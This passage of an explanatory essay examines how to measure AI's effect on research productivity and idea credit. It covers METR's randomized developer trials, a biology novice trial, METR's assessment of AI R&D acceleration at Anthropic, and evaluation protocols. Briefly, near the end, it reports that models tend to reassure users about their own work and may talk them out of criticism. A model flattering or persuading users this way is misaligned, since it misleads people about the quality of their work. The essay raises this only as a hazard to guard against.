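Users also say that a model made them faster or better at their work, but they can't easily know this because they can't do the same task for the first time both with and without it. A randomised trial addresses this problem by randomly assigning when people may use the model, so that the tasks done with and without it are otherwise alike on average.

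The best-known trial of this kind came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Fixing the tasks beforehand mattered because AI can make code longer without making it do more, and a trial that counted lines would have recorded the extra length as progress.

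For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers' forecasts implied that it would take 76 minutes with AI. Their estimates after the study implied 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119. Experts in economics had also expected AI to save time, by 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning by 38 per cent.

Becker and colleagues' measurement of AI tools is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and even for those tools the estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent more time with AI. The study is still useful because people who had just done the work were wrong about whether the tool had saved them time. But it didn't examine whose ideas went into the code, and a programmer could have known exactly which lines the model wrote and still misjudged the time.

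METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks, and the new programmers took 4 per cent less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, because both confidence intervals include increases in time of up to 9 per cent.

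METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

In an invented example, a programmer has ten one-hour tasks. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six, saving two hours in ten, or 20 per cent. If the programmer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers seven tasks and AI saves half an hour on them, or 7 per cent. The trial would correctly measure the saving on those seven tasks but greatly understate the saving across all ten.

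A model's test scores can't stand in for a trial with people, because written tests don't measure a beginner's manual skill or whether they know what to ask the model. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from these models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

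The result doesn't show that the models were useless to novices. If half of novices would succeed without a model and 60 per cent with one, a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Neither trial examined whether a model helps scientists think of better explanations, which is what the lake researcher would want to know.

### How METR weighed the opinions of Anthropic's staff

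AI companies use their own models for research and have published their employees' opinions of how much this helps. METR has repeatedly had to judge how much these opinions count as evidence.

METR's own survey gave it some reason for caution. METR (2026) found in May that respondents put AI's increase to the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and the increase to their speed at 3 times. The two can differ because AI may speed up work that wasn't worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, perhaps because they had in mind the programmers who felt faster with AI but weren't.

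In the same month, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic cited a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was a problem, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the company's conclusion because of other evidence about the model.

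Another Anthropic survey suggested that a model called Mythos had made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. A published average would not show whether the answers were careful estimates or quick guesses.

Counting output doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the counts can be hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

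From August to October 2026, METR was able to compare opinions of this kind with Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on training records, scores for unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) give the assessment's main figures.

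| Evidence | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls | About 12 times | How much faster people thought they did their own work |
| Index of benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times | How much faster Anthropic's models were improving |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same |
| The same index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | The pace of improvement across companies |
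| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | How much faster Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks |

Staff had answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. This seems right, even if nobody exaggerated. The polls were about people's own tasks, whereas METR wanted to know how fast the company's models were improving. Someone may well write the code for an experiment in a twelfth of the time, then wait as long as before for the model to train.

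The figure of about 2 is a judgement. METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, and its team wasn't unanimous. The figure also rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but readers can't check. News reports also left out some of the qualifications. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) says Anthropic is "developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year", without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

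METR also estimated that roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation, but one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus. METR had no control group for this estimate, since it couldn't compare Anthropic with an identical company that did the same work without AI.

Even perfect data might not give a single percentage for AI's share of a speedup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiring alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, AI alone to 1.67 times, and that together they doubled it (1.2 × 1.67 ≈ 2). AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase if it is added after the hiring (0.8 of the extra 1.0), but only 67 per cent if it is added before. Because the two causes multiply each other's effects, there is no natural way to divide the increase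 between them, as Lewontin argued about genes and environment.

### When a partner only hands ideas back

A doubling in pace doesn't show that the AI had any of the ideas. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. On this account, people could have come up with all the hypotheses.

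Testing more of a researcher's hunches can make a discovery much more likely. Suppose a researcher has 20 hunches, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being right. Testing five gives a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one that is right (1 − 0.95⁵), and testing all 20 gives a 64 per cent chance. A model that did only the programming needed to test all 20 instead of five would have nearly tripled the researcher's chance of a discovery, but it would get no credit in an evaluation that counted only who had each idea.

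A partner that does no programming either, and only restates the user's ideas more sharply, is harder to evaluate. The lake researcher got some of this, though the phrase "delayed trophic release" added almost nothing. Suppose the model had replied, "You think salt kills the grazers and the algae then multiply. Why would that take two years?" Every idea in this reply is the researcher's, but the question points to the weakest part of the explanation, which someone who has had a hunch for months may no longer notice.

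Some experimental evidence suggests that being asked to explain something helps people learn it. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues had 14 schoolchildren read a passage about blood circulation and explain it to themselves after each line, while 10 others read the passage twice. The children who had to explain it learned more, although nobody told them anything that wasn't in the text.

The experiment was small, and the children were learning established facts rather than looking for new ones. It also supports having a chatbot ask questions more than having it paraphrase, because the children benefited from producing explanations, and a chatbot that turns a half-formed thought into a finished paragraph produces the explanation for the user. Students also found Garfinkel's random yes-or-no answers helpful, but he recorded what they thought of the advice, not whether it solved their problems.

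A trial could measure the value of reflection by dividing researchers into three groups. One would work without a model, one with a model instructed to only restate and question what the researchers say, and one with the same model unrestricted. Judges who didn't know which group each proposal came from would score the results. If the average scores were 50, 58 and 60 out of 100, then a partner that added no ideas could have provided 8 of the 10 points gained with the unrestricted model. Someone would have to read the restricted model's transcripts to check that it added no ideas, because a question like "could it be something in the bottom water?" gives away part of an answer.

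The trial should also record how confident the researchers become, because they can mistake a fluent restatement of their own ideas for a second opinion. If their confidence rose equally for good and bad proposals, they would lose some of the time saved in writing proposals by pursuing the bad ones. But if the proposals improved, a laboratory would be right to pay for the model even if the model contributed no ideas of its own, as long as the laboratory didn't credit it with any.

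### A protocol for one researcher

A single researcher can't run a trial, but can keep the evidence that usually goes missing. Most of these steps take a few minutes.

1. Before the first message, write down up to five explanations you have already considered, with a rough probability for each, and date the note. You can't reconstruct this list after reading the model's answer.
2. Turn off memory and describe the observations without your explanation. Save the answer, then open a second chat and give your own idea. If the lake researcher had done this, the first chat would have shown whether the model brought up the grazers unprompted.
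3. Keep the whole transcript, with the model's full name and the files you supplied, because the finished page won't show who supplied what.
4. On the day an idea starts to look important, restate it in one plain sentence and look for that claim, under any wording, in your notes and earlier messages. Mark it as yours, the model's, prompted by a hint, or unknown. After a week, your memory will be a poor guide, and your confidence in it won't tell you when it is wrong.
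5. Search for earlier publications before calling the idea new. An idea that is missing from your notes may still be in somebody's paper.
6. Check whether the idea is any good, using a different model and then an experiment.
7. In the write-up, give the source of each main idea separately, so that readers can trace it.

For the sixth step, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* recommends taking the work to a leading model that has never seen it, preferably through a new account. The suggested prompt refers to "the attached project" without saying whose it is, since models tend to reassure people about their own work. The user should decide how much weight to give the verdict before reading it. Otherwise it is easy to believe a favourable answer and find reasons to dismiss a critical one, so the check could only raise the user's confidence.

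The post also warns against taking the criticism back to the original model, which may talk the user out of it. The next and more important test is to register in advance a specific prediction that could turn out to be false. For the lake, the grazing explanation predicts that grazers will decline before the blooms, and the phosphorus explanation predicts that the bottom water will lose its oxygen first. One commenter objects that a lot of good science starts without a hypothesis or an experiment. The author largely agrees but keeps the rule because people who have been fooled would be the most likely to exempt themselves from it.

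These checks test whether an idea is sound, but they don't show who came up with it. Asking the new model wouldn't help, because the document it reads already contains the idea, so the notes and the open question have to come first.

### A protocol for an evaluator

Someone who evaluates a model for a laboratory or a funder has more people and money, and can answer all three questions with one set of problems.

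1. Say in advance which results would count as success on each question. Otherwise a good score for the model alone can quietly become a claim that it helps researchers.
2. Collect the problems from the researchers before deciding who gets the model, and record every problem they hold back. METR's second trial shows that the missing ones may be those where AI helps most.
3. Have the researchers seal their existing ideas about each problem. Without this, the study can measure whether the model helped but not whether anyone credited it correctly.
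4. Let chance decide which problems each researcher tackles without a model, with one that may only restate and question, and with an unrestricted one. Nobody should get the same problem twice, since they can't forget what they learned the first time.
5. Keep the sessions short and pay well. METR is considering this for its own trials, so that people who have come to depend on AI will accept working without it. Report how many drop out of each group.
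6. Have experts judge the finished work without knowing how the researchers produced it, and record the time separately. Counts of pages, code or ideas would reward a model for being wordy.
7. Run the model alone on the same problems, several times each. Where it does well alone but the researchers do no better with it, the obstacle lies in how they use it.
8. A week later, ask the researchers where each main idea came from, and compare their answers with the sealed notes and transcripts. Report overcrediting and undercrediting as separate rates, because an average of the two could look like accuracy.
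9. Ask how much time they think the model saved before showing them the measured figure. The difference indicates how far to trust the same people's estimates when no trial is running.
10. Count a missing answer as missing, and publish enough of the data for someone else to redo the analysis.

The eighth step needs a record of every session, which researchers may not want to share when their ideas are unpublished. An evaluator could let researchers split their own transcripts into ideas and show the judges only those ideas, but would then have to trust the researchers not to leave any out. To check for omissions, an outsider bound to secrecy could read the whole transcript for a sample of sessions and count the missing ideas.
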